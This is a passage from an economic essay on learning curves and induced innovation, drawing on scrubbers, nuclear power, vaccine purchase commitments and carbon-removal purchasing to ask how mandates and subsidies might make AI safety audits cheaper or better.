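The two wartime studies reach different conclusions about what kind of demand matters. Lafond and colleagues find that monthly output has a negligible effect once they account for cumulative output. Ilzetzki finds that the effect of cumulative output fades very quickly once current production is accounted for, but warns that the two are hard to separate. If savings depend on current volume, a mandate has to continue for them to last. Ilzetzki's finding could also mean that factories learned from experience and then forgot much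 of it.

### Forgetting

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard examined the costs of a commercial aircraft maker and rejected the simple learning curve, in which unit cost always falls as cumulative output rises. The data much more strongly supported a model in which experience fades over time. Ilzetzki puts the rate Benkard found at 5% a month. At that rate, a plant that stopped production would lose 46% of its accumulated experience in a year and 71% in two.

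Forgetting also limits how much steady production can lower cost. If a firm forgets 5% of its experience each month, its stock of experience stops growing when it equals 20 months' output, because the firm then forgets as much as it learns. After that, cost falls further only if demand rises. Under a law that required 100 audits a year, auditors' experience would level off at the equivalent of about 167 audits. Savings would therefore stop before the first doubling from 100 to 200, whereas the ordinary formula predicts that they would slow but never end.

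Other evidence suggests that forgetting is slower, or at least avoidable. Allowing for forgetting made little difference to Lafond and colleagues' estimates. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis describes research on strikes at the makers of the MD-80 and Lockheed L-1011 airliners. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers took over production-line jobs, so the firms kept much of their knowledge while the workers were away. A break in orders may do more lasting harm if it leads a firm to disband its team.

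Experience can also become obsolete even while demand continues. Benkard found that only part of the experience from building one generation of an aircraft carried over to the next. AI tests change quickly, so replacing old tests with new ones could destroy more experience than any pause in demand.

### Coal and nuclear power

Some technologies have stopped getting cheaper, or have become more expensive, despite decades of experience. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the costs of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. Between 1908 and 1970, the cost of building a plant fell by about 80% per kilowatt of capacity. It then doubled by 1987 and stayed roughly flat after that. One reason for the increase was new pollution rules, which required extra equipment and made plants more complicated to build. Construction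 also took longer, and new plants became smaller, but the causes of much of the increase remain unclear.

Part of the increase came from making the later plants cleaner. McNerney and colleagues argue that a cost trend may hold only while a product has to meet the same requirements. The price of Ford's Model T fell smoothly for two decades, but Ford then replaced it with better cars that cost more. If regulators keep raising the standard for AI safety tests, each new standard could push the price up even while testers are learning, and a regulator might be right to accept that.

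The cost of coal power also depends on the price of coal, which rose and fell for more than a century without a long-term trend. Fuel costs per unit of electricity still fell for a long time because plants got more electricity from each tonne, but average efficiency stopped improving around 1960, when plants converted about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Since then, the price of coal has set a floor on the cost of the electricity. Better construction could bring the total cost closer to that floor but could not lower the floor.

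Nuclear power did worse. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 American plants, which means that construction costs more than doubled each time cumulative capacity doubled. Because the average might have hidden some successful designs, the paper also examined the four standard reactor designs with the most capacity separately. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. Published projections nevertheless assumed that costs would fall by 1% to 10% with each doubling.

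For one standard reactor design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from reactor hardware. According to a US government cost database, the causes were a growing number of safety rules, design changes during construction to meet them, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Safety rules were therefore only part of the explanation. Workers on recent projects were also up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

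Builders may still have learned something despite this record. Outside forces can also raise costs. When they do, h is negative and the fitted slope, b + h/g, is lower than the true b. A large enough outside increase would hide any learning. Extra orders would then make each plant cheaper than it would otherwise have been, even though plant costs still rose.

### Traits that predict learning

Solar panels and nuclear plants both had generous government support, so demand alone can't explain why their costs diverged. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies (12, according to Malhotra's university, IIT Delhi) and linked the differences to design complexity and how much each unit has to be customized for its user or site.

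A product's complexity depends on how many parts it has and how tightly they interact. In the podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* with David Roberts, Schmidt suggests asking whether a change to one component would force changes to others. A phone can take a larger battery without other changes, but longer blades might destroy a wind turbine unless engineers redesigned the rest of it. Solar panels and LEDs are simple by this measure, cars and wind turbines are in the middle, and nuclear plants are complex.

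Products also vary in how much they are customised. A solar panel is much the same in India as in Switzerland. A rooftop solar system combines standard parts with a layout that suits the roof, and insulating an old building requires a design that fits the existing structure. Malhotra and Schmidt expect the highest learning rates for products that are both simple and standardised, and the lowest for those that are very complex or very customised.

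A complicated manufacturing process seems to help costs fall, even when the product is simple. Schmidt contrasts solar panels, which take hundreds of manufacturing steps, with a stone axe, which takes about five and leaves little to improve. Large plants may also leave plenty to improve, but engineers have to wait years to try a new idea on the next one, which another country may build. A factory that makes thousands of panels a day can test a change almost immediately.

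The two traits are a useful guide, but the evidence for them is limited. Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which technologies had become cheaper when they proposed the explanation, and rating a technology's complexity takes judgement. They call for more systematic ways of measuring both traits. Bradt found that Californian solar installers learned quickly, so some customisation need not prevent large savings in one part of the work.

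Together with the wartime, coal and nuclear evidence, their work suggests that extra demand is most likely to lower a product's cost if:

- producers make many units, with little time between one and the next;
- the units are similar enough for improvements to one to apply to the rest;
- producers can change one part without redesigning the others;
- the production process has many steps that still leave room for improvement;
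- the requirements stay fairly stable while producers learn;
- no expensive ingredient keeps the total high;
- orders are steady enough for firms to keep experienced people.

Past data can provide a further check if output once changed for reasons unrelated to price, as it did in the war.

Governments can influence several of these traits. Wind turbine makers began with many different designs and gradually settled on common platforms that they adapt to local conditions. Schmidt proposes attaching a standardisation process to policies that pay for deployment. China's nuclear programme suggests how much this might achieve. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have been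 largely stable since. It attributes this to stable regulation, coordinated designs, domestic suppliers and a dependable flow of new projects. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imported ones.

China also had cheap state finance and productive construction workers, so standard designs and steady rules explain only part of its results. Eash-Gates and colleagues also caution that independently verified cost data from China are largely missing. France, by contrast, moved from a proven American reactor design to a national version around the 1980s. According to Liu and colleagues, the change hindered standardisation and sent construction costs soaring, even though France was still ordering reactors.

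## Sulphur scrubbers, a technology bought because the law required it

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it from the smoke. In the most common kind, the smoke passes through a mixture of water and limestone, and the sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone to form gypsum. Scrubbers are large and expensive, and they don't help the plant generate electricity.

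Scrubbers are a closer match than solar panels for AI safety checks because power plants gain little from them except compliance with the law, although some plants supply the resulting gypsum to wallboard makers. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) describes the market for this kind of equipment as one that government defines entirely. London had the first commercial scrubbers in 1926, but by 1971 only three were running at American power plants.

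### Four American rules

Congress began funding research on air pollution in 1955 and passed further laws in 1963 and 1967, but none of them forced power plants across the country to cut their emissions. The much stronger Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on sulphur dioxide in the air without considering the cost, and required each state to plan how its existing plants would meet them. Utilities challenged this in court and finally lost in 1976. In 1971 the EPA also set an emissions limit for new plants, about 75% below the average at the time. A new plant could meet it by installing a scrubber or burning low-sulphur coal. The number of American scrubber vendors rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

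Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act and the EPA's 1979 standard, new plants could no longer comply just by switching to low-sulphur coal. They had to remove between 70% and 90% of their sulphur dioxide, depending on the coal, so in practice every new coal plant needed a scrubber. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), the purpose was to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal. The rule did not apply to existing plants, so many utilities kept those running instead of building new ones, and demand for scrubbers grew more slowly than vendors had expected.

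In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, about 260 of the dirtiest generating units needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and their owners could sell any permits they did not use. The scheme expanded to more than 2,000 units in 2000. Plants could once again choose how to comply, and railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western states. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers accounted for 45% of the fall in emissions in 1995 and switching fuels accounted for the other 55%.

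### How inventors responded

Taylor and colleagues used patents to measure how much invention these rules prompted. With help from the field's patent examiner, they found 2,681 American patents related to sulphur dioxide control from 1887 to 1997. Inventors filed at most four a year before the late 1960s, even though the government had funded research since 1955. After 1970 they never filed fewer than 76 a year.

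They also used a keyword search to build a narrower set of 1,237 patents, and compared both sets with the dates of the main laws and one serious but unsuccessful bill. The statistical test marked the years when inventors were likely to be responding to each event. These markers explained 64% of the year-to-year variation in the narrower set and 39% in the broader one. Public research spending explained only 4% in the broader set and almost none in the narrower one.

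The fair comparison is between 39% and 4%, which come from the same patents, but even that probably makes regulation look more important than it was. The researchers had to judge how long each switch should stay on, which gave them some room to fit the data, while the spending figures were fixed. Public research may also produce knowledge that nobody patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power station, which belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. Taylor and colleagues call the facility key to the scrubbers now in use around the world.

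The EPA had a legal reason to fund scrubber research. Its 1971 standard had to rest on technology that had been adequately demonstrated, and utilities were suing on the grounds that scrubbers had not been. The agency's research spending peaked in 1975 as it tried to prove them wrong. A regulator that wants to require a new kind of AI test may also have to pay to demonstrate it, because developers have little reason to help show that the test works.

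From 1973 the EPA also funded a regular conference, the SO₂ Symposium, where plant operators, vendors and researchers could compare results. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed agreed that it was essential, and at least one thought the conversations that followed were more useful than the formal papers. In the early years, 20% of the co-authorship links in those papers connected different types of organisation, such as a utility and a vendor, but that share rose substantially after the 1979 standard. Taylor and colleagues think the stricter rule encouraged people to work together, although growing public concern about acid rain may have helped.

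The strictness of the rules also influenced what people invented. Cleaning coal before burning it reduces emissions, but removes less than 30% of the sulphur. Patents for coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s, while plants could still use it to meet the rules, and dropped sharply once the 1979 standard made it insufficient for new plants.

### Costs rose before they fell

Early scrubbers were unreliable. They corroded and clogged with solids, sometimes after only a few days, and workers had to clear them with shovels, jackhammers or even dynamite. Vendors had assumed that cheap materials would do and that the remaining problems would be easy to solve. Yeh and Rubin (2011) report in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* that costs rose by as much as a factor of five as engineers redesigned the equipment to work properly. Costs did not start to fall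 until the 1980s, after about a decade of experience. Yeh and Rubin suspect that the new rules made plants install first-generation equipment too quickly for anyone to learn much from it. In the first few years of the policy, mandated demand would have seemed to make scrubbers more expensive.

Scrubbers later became much cheaper. *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (2004) tracks the cost of a scrubber that removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. In 1997 dollars, it cost $254 per kilowatt of plant capacity in 1976 and about half as much twenty years later. The learning rate was 11%, so halving the cost took about six doublings of installed capacity. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues attribute most of the saving to research, which produced better materials, simpler designs and a better understanding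 of the chemistry, though competition between vendors may also have lowered prices.

Operating costs fell faster. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants that had run scrubbers for at least twelve years. Each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising them fell by 17%. Much of this fall came from learning by doing. In the late 1970s, the crew that ran the boiler typically ran the scrubber too, under a mechanical engineer. By the 1980s, utilities were hiring chemical engineers or training specialist operators. Practice seems to have mattered more for scrubbers than in solar factories, perhaps because a scrubber needs constant attention after delivery.

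These learning rates have the weakness Nordhaus identified, because they don't separate out progress that would have happened anyway. But reverse causality is less of a concern than for solar panels, because plants bought most of the scrubbers to comply with rules rather than because the price had dropped.

Scrubber costs later rose despite the industry's experience. Power Magazine's *What's That Scrubber Going to Cost?* reports industry surveys in which the average cost was $319 per kilowatt in 2007, up 21% from the 2005 survey. Total project costs rose by about a further 28% in the 2008 survey. The main reason was rapidly rising commodity prices. These figures are for scrubbers added to existing plants, which cost more than those built into new ones, so they can't be compared directly with the $254.

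### Cheaper compliance and cleaner air

New inventions might make scrubbers cost less to run or remove more sulphur. Popp examined which they did, using data on 180 scrubbers that American plants installed between 1973 and 1997.

Popp first estimated the stock of useful knowledge available in each year by adding up past patents. A new patent takes time to influence the equipment that firms sell, and eventually it becomes obsolete, so each patent counts for

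e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

where s is the number of years since it was granted. The first factor represents obsolescence and the second the gradual spread of the idea. With these rates, a patent has its greatest influence after four years. Popp then tested whether scrubbers performed better when plants installed them at a time of greater knowledge, allowing for the regulations each plant faced, the price of low-sulphur coal and other influences.

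| | Scrubber mandate (before 1990) | Tradable permits (1990s) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one patent on the share of sulphur dioxide removed | 0.0003 percentage points (not statistically significant) | 0.024 percentage points |
| Effect of one patent on a scrubber's yearly operating cost | $4,077 lower | $6,445 lower |
| New scrubbers designed to remove more than 90% | 17% (under the 1979 standard) | 85% |

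A single patent has a small effect, but inventors obtained about 70 a year. At that rate, a year's patents from before 1990 would have cut the average scrubber's operating cost by nearly a tenth but barely changed the share of sulphur dioxide it removed. A year's patents from the 1990s lowered costs too, and also raised the share removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

The difference follows from what each policy rewarded. Under the 1979 standard, a utility that removed 95% of its sulphur dioxide was no better off than one that removed 90%, but any cut in operating costs saved it money. Of the 41 scrubbers built under that standard, 18 were designed for exactly 90%. Under the permit system, every extra ton that a scrubber removed left the utility with a permit it could sell, so utilities gained financially from both higher removal rates and lower operating costs.

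Taylor and colleagues doubt that permits were better for innovation. By 1989 the best scrubbers could already remove 95%, and most of the improvement in both performance and building costs came before the permit system. The two findings are compatible if vendors already knew how to build a 95% scrubber but American utilities rarely had a reason to buy one. In that case, the permits may have spread existing designs as much as they encouraged new ones. Popp checked for this by assuming that patents took 17 years to reach their full effect, and found that those from before 1990 still contributed almost nothing to removal. That is reassuring, but the test cannot show which inventions were used in which scrubbers.

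The evidence from the 1990s is also thin, because it comes from only 26 scrubbers at unusual plants. Most utilities responded to the permit system by changing fuel at many of their plants and installing a few highly effective scrubbers, so the plants that got scrubbers were probably those where removing a lot of sulphur was most worthwhile.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. Some are very valuable and others are almost worthless, so Popp's figures describe an average patent. Firms' willingness to patent their ideas may change over time, and much of what scrubber operators learned from experience never appeared in a patent. Patent counts can also mislead about the effects of policy. Patents related to sulphur dioxide made up a shrinking share of all American patents after 1990, which on its own would suggest that the permits had discouraged innovation.

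The main implication for AI safety is that a rule requiring a particular test is likely to produce cheaper ways of passing that test. The scrubber mandate at least set a measurable minimum, since a scrubber required to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide had to do so however cheap it became, whereas an audit can become uninformative and still count as an audit. A scheme closer to the permit system would pay testers for the serious flaws they find, so that a better test earned them more than a cheaper one.

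### The ratchet effect

Firms have no reason to exceed a fixed standard, and they may avoid improving their technology if the regulator will raise the standard in response. Suppose a utility's engineers discover how to remove 95% of the sulphur dioxide. If the regulator hears about it and makes 95% the new minimum, the utility will have to achieve it at every new plant, perhaps at considerable expense, and would have been better off keeping the discovery secret. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Popp mentions it as a possible further reason why inventors neglected removal before 1990, but does not test it.

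Under American law, any improvement demonstrated at one plant could become a requirement for the next. The EPA had to review the standards for new plants every four years. From 1987, companies applying for permits to build major new sources of pollution had to consider the most stringent available control first, and could use a weaker one only if they showed that the stronger one was technically or economically infeasible.

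The ratchet deters the firms that have to comply, but not necessarily their suppliers. A vendor with the only scrubber that could remove 95% of the sulphur would benefit if the law required 95%. The history of car exhausts suggests that this difference matters. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, recounts that the US government sued Detroit's three big carmakers in 1969 for colluding to suppress emissions-control technology. A few years later, a new supplier to the industry introduced the catalytic converter, which let carmakers comply at much lower cost than they had expected. An AI developer that invents a more revealing test of its own models is in the carmakers' position, while an independent testing firm is in the supplier's.

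Some researchers nevertheless recommend standards that get stricter. Hart lists the expectation of tightening among twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, and Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards about every five years. The effect probably depends on what triggers the increase. Firms gain by preparing for a standard that rises on a fixed, known schedule, but if it rises only when a firm reveals that it can do better, they gain by keeping quiet. Taylor and colleagues want regulators to strengthen standards as technology advances, which leaves some risk that firms will hide their progress.

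### Nitrogen oxides and the countries that waited

Coal plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain and smog. The most effective control is selective catalytic reduction, which can remove 80% to 90% of them. A plant injects ammonia into the hot exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns the oxides into nitrogen and water. As with scrubbers, plants installed the system when rules left them little alternative. Japan first used it at a coal plant in 1980, and Germany adopted it widely in the mid-1980s. American rules were weak enough for plants to comply with cheaper burners, and no American coal plant used it until 1993.

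Invention followed the same order. Yeh, Rubin and colleagues, in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, studied 5,071 American patents, which foreign inventors can also obtain. Japanese inventors' patents for cleaning exhaust gases surged from 1974 to 1980, and German inventors' patents surged from 1982 to 1992, as each country tightened its rules. American inventors' patents did not surge in the same way, even after the United States introduced strict rules in the 1990s. By then American plants could buy mature technology, or license it from companies such as Hitachi and Siemens.

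The cost of building sulphur scrubbers has fallen by about 12% to 14% with each doubling of worldwide capacity. Estimates of the equivalent fall in operating costs vary much more. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues put it at 28% in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (2004), Yeh and colleagues at 42% in 2005, and Rubin, Yeh and colleagues at 13% in *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (2007).

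The higher figures are probably overestimates. They come from engineers' forecasts for new plants, not from what plants spent, and the early forecasts were very pessimistic. Manufacturers initially guaranteed the catalyst for only one year, so forecasters assumed that plants would have to replace it every year. By 1997, forecasters expected it to last about nine years. Part of that increase came from technical improvement, and part from discovering that the catalyst lasted longer than manufacturers had guaranteed. The 2004 paper treats its 28% as an upper limit.

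The inflation-adjusted price of the catalyst fell from $830 to $220 per cubic foot between 1987 and 2000, with no matching fall in the price of the metals it contains. Plants also needed less catalyst to do the same job.

Learning rates of 11% to 14% for building costs are somewhat below the 16% median that the 2004 paper gives for energy technologies, most of which have customers without a mandate. Regulation alone therefore created substantial learning curves, though they were less steep than solar's. If a cost falls by 12% with each doubling of output, it takes about 18 doublings, or roughly 270,000 times the starting output, to fall tenfold. Full audits of a few frontier AI developers could not reach that volume.

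The United States benefited from waiting, much as other countries benefited from German spending on solar panels. Japanese and German plants paid for the early experience, which let American plants buy a cheaper and more reliable product. But nitrogen oxide emissions from American power plants stayed roughly constant from 1978 until the mid-1990s, so the public breathed dirtier air because of the delay. A country that waited for others to develop AI audits would likewise go without their protection in the meantime.

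### When the expected demand did not arrive

Vendors and inventors respond to the demand they expect, and demand for scrubbers repeatedly fell short of their expectations. After the 1979 standard, utilities built fewer new plants than vendors had hoped. Several vendors left the business or merged. Others survived by selling abroad, especially after Germany required scrubbers on its large coal plants in the 1980s.

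The disappointment in 1990 was worse for "dry" scrubbers, which use less water and cost less than the usual wet kind but remove less sulphur. During the 1980s, Congress repeatedly considered bills on acid rain, and people in the industry came to expect that every coal plant would soon need a cheap, moderately effective scrubber. Inventors worked on dry scrubbers, and the EPA moved its own research in the same direction. Patents reached one of their peaks in 1988, a year after the most serious bill, which never became law. The permit system that Congress finally passed made it cheaper for a utility to burn low-sulphur coal at most of its plants and install a few highly effective wet scrubbers. The expected market for dry scrubbers vanished, and the market for wet ones was smaller than vendors had expected.

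Low permit prices further reduced the reward for removing more sulphur. Early forecasts put permits at $250 to $350 a ton, but prices soon dropped to around $100 and occasionally lower. Vendors and the utilities' joint research institute cut back their research. The government also wound down its programmes, and workers dismantled the Shawnee test facility in 1994. Taylor and colleagues think public research was no longer necessary by then because wet scrubbers had matured. A similar decline in research could do more harm in AI, where testing methods have to keep up with new models.

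Sometimes a rule fails to create demand because it requires more than anyone can deliver. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. Hart reports that they spent a decade lobbying and suing but did little new development, and that the state had to scale back the rule because they could not make such cars at a reasonable price. Scrubbers, by contrast, already existed in 1970, though they were expensive and unreliable. A law that required developers to prove a model safe by examining its internal workings might fail in the same way as California's if interpretability researchers could not yet provide such a proof.

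Inventors respond even to laws that never pass, so Taylor and colleagues consider whether a government could get innovation cheaply by threatening to regulate without doing so. Polluters would avoid the cost of compliance while inventors prepared for a market that might never exist. Taylor and colleagues reject the idea because someone would eventually challenge the empty threat, and inventors who had prepared for the wrong rule would lose their investment, as the developers of dry scrubbers did.

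## Subsidies and purchase commitments that steer invention

Inventors can lose their investment, as the developers of dry scrubbers did. A government that wants a particular invention can reduce this risk by paying for part of the research or by promising to buy the result. Both are attempts to bring about induced innovation.

### Why expected sales attract research

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that changes in the relative prices of inputs, such as labour and energy, lead people to invent. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) mentions a study of air conditioners that fits this idea. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model at Sears, an American department store, became much cheaper but not much more efficient. During the 1980s, its price changed little but it became far more efficient. The study's researchers attribute this efficiency gain to higher energy prices.

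In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors applied a theory of directed technical change to pollution. In this theory, firms decide which technology to improve as well as how much to spend on research. *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (Baum, Lööf and colleagues, 2026) explains that new research builds on old research. Polluting technologies have had most of the research in the past, so they keep attracting it. A temporary tax or subsidy can redirect firms towards clean technologies, which later attract research without help.

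Research on AI capabilities has a similar head start over safety research, and its market is much larger. A temporary subsidy may not be enough to change that, because safety tests, unlike clean electricity, do not replace something people already buy, and demand for them could disappear when the subsidy ends.

Put simply, a firm invests in research if

expected sales × share of sales it keeps as profit > cost of research

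Acemoglu and Linn's model adds the risk that a rival will soon make something better. Let π be the yearly profit from the best drug of its kind, n the average number of improvements a year, and r the interest rate. Each improvement takes the market away from the previous leader, so the lead is worth π/(r + n). Firms keep starting research until the lead is worth no more than R, the average cost of making an improvement, which gives

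n = π/R − r

If an improvement costs $30 million and the interest rate is 10%, a profit of $6 million a year leads to an improvement every ten years on average, and a profit of $9 million a year leads to one every five. A profit of $3 million or less leads to none, because it would at most cover the interest on the research. A 50% increase in profit can therefore double the rate of invention, while a very small market may attract no research.

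### A safety method that rivals can copy

Suppose one of five frontier developers could spend $30 million on a new interpretability tool that would save each developer $20 million by catching faults before release. The tool would be worth $100 million to the industry. But if the other four can copy it for free, the inventor gains only its own $20 million and loses $10 million overall, so each developer would rather wait for another to build it. If the tool would also benefit the public, even more value is lost when no one builds it, because the inventor captures none of that benefit either.

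Several policies would make the tool worth developing:

| Policy | Inventor's gain | Inventor's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $30m | −$10m |
| Government refunds 40% of the research cost | $20m | $18m | $2m |
| Government pays $15 million for a working tool | $35m | $30m | $5m |
| Rivals pay a quarter of their savings to use the tool | $40m | $30m | $10m |
| A new rule doubles the tool's value to each developer | $40m | $30m | $10m |

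Like the policy in the last row, a mandate makes the tool more valuable but doesn't stop copying. The inventor still captures only a fifth of the value, so the tool would have to be worth more than $150 million to the industry for a mandate alone to make it worth developing.

### How strongly firms respond

Between 1986 and 1993, three American policies made it more profitable to sell vaccines against six diseases. Health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. Medicare, which insures older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. A compensation fund protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Because the policies were meant to get more people vaccinated, not to encourage research, they are a useful test of whether higher profits lead to more invention.

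Vaccine research was growing in general, so in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein compared the change in new clinical trials for these vaccines with the change for diseases that the policies did not affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in trials. Each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led to roughly six cents of extra yearly investment.

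Finkelstein found no effect on patents or animal tests, although the data on those earlier stages were poorer. All six diseases already had vaccines, and for most of them the new research was what economists call business stealing, in which firms spend money to win customers from one another without making anybody healthier. But for one disease, the new research did more good than giving more people the old vaccine. A mandate for AI evaluations might similarly attract many firms to a kind of test that already exists and only sometimes produce a much better one.

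Acemoglu and Linn studied a change in demand that no policy caused. As America's baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for those that middle-aged people take. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Potential market counts only people and their incomes, though, and other data suggest that actual sales grew by about 4% when potential market grew by 1%, so new drugs probably increased roughly in line with sales. Firms also seemed to anticipate changes in the market by 10 to 20 years, which they could do because ageing, unlike most laws, is easy to predict.

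The evidence from energy is broader but less precise. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 papers. They found that higher energy prices and policies that build markets increased patenting in all but a few cases, and that the cost of almost every technology fell as investment in it accumulated. They think costs fell mainly because the technologies were used on a large scale, but acknowledge that studies of patents do not usually check whether the patented inventions lowered costs, and that studies of costs do not directly test what caused them to fall.

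Baum and colleagues found one of the exceptions in about 7,000 patents from more than 2,000 firms active in 12 European countries. Firms obtained more solar patents when electricity prices, research subsidies and public investment in solar installations were higher, but fewer when feed-in tariffs were more generous. The tariff result is hard to reconcile with Gerarden's evidence that subsidies for buyers led panel makers to innovate. Perhaps the tariffs mostly rewarded manufacturers for making better panels, not for patenting in Europe. Baum and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim causation.

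### A promise to buy vaccines

A purchase commitment, also called an advance market commitment, is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated standard. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* why a vaccine maker might need one. The firm has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Buyers can then insist on a price that barely covers production costs, and a firm that foresees this will not invest. A company that builds an expensive testing tool for a handful of frontier developers is in a similarly weak position.

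The best-known commitment began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, offered firms ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Each firm's share of the $1.5 billion equalled the share it promised to supply of the projected need, which was 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%. This entitled each of them to $225 million, which they received as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of their supply.

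Tying the money to capacity was important. If Gavi had simply paid a subsidy for each dose, a firm with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, cite an estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those people the vaccine would have reached without the commitment. They compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

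The programme did much less for research. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries had existed since 2000, and vaccines for the other strains were already in late-stage trials. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up work on new vaccines, though the commitment did encourage firms to supply multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) show in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the appropriate terms for a commitment depend heavily on how close the product is to market. When a product is nearly finished, the buyer is mostly paying for the factories to make it.

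*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, reports that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which lowered their prices by only about 15% over a decade. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 left an estimated 26 million children without access to the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the firms would probably have taken part for less. But they calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse, because the vaccine was worth much more than it cost.

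The price of pneumococcal vaccine for Gavi countries fell from $3.50 in 2010 to $2.90 by early 2020. It reached $2 when the Serum Institute of India entered the market, and is now $1.55, according to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement. Most of the fall came from this new competitor, which had also received direct research funding. Buying hundreds of millions of doses from the first two firms had lowered the price much less. If an AI audit mandate gave most of the work to two large firms, their fees might also stay high even if experience lowered their costs.

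### A promise to buy carbon removal

Frontier is a more ambitious commitment, because most of what it buys barely existed when it started. Companies such as Stripe, Google and Shopify use the fund to buy carbon removal, in which suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Frontier launched in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. A further $915 million in June 2026 brought the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

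Most of the money goes into contracts that pay an agreed price per tonne, only once the supplier delivers it. Frontier also pays some early-stage companies in advance and funds a little research directly. In September 2026, for example, it announced $2.1 million in grants for four projects on adding alkaline minerals to the sea.

By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* page listed contracts for 1.84 million tonnes at a cost of $679 million. Suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tonnes, or 5%. More than two-thirds of those had arrived since November 2025, so deliveries are speeding up. But in a January 2026 letter, Frontier told its buyers that many suppliers had been late or had fallen short.

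Prices show little sign of falling yet. Contracts signed since November 2025 work out at about $415 a tonne, compared with $363 for earlier ones. The increase may only mean that Frontier is buying a different mix of methods. Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* gives an average of $715 a tonne for capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air and $332 for methods that use plants and organic waste.

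The rest of the market looks no better. *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) estimates a learning rate of about 1% from contract prices. The rate is 8% for power plants that burn plant material and capture the carbon dioxide, and negative for several other methods. These figures are uncertain because few contracts disclose a price and suppliers have delivered only 1.2% of the tonnes they have sold. Meissner and colleagues suggest some prices may be rising because firms are discovering what the work costs, much as the makers of early scrubbers did.

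Microsoft bought 90% of all tonnes under contract and has said it will pause new contracts. Frontier has concluded that corporate buyers can only start a market. It will now favour projects that governments are likely to pay for, through regulation or direct purchases, by the time its contracts expire. A fund that bought AI safety tools would probably also need a mandate to follow it.

The effect on invention is more encouraging. According to Frontier, the number of companies working on carbon removal has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, though other buyers deserve some of the credit. In 2022 no independent registry had rules for verifying permanent removal, but registries now verify deliveries from all the main methods. Frontier could start before those rules existed because it knew what it wanted to count. Carbon removal has a standard unit, as solar power does, but AI safety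 has none.

### Can the buyer define success?

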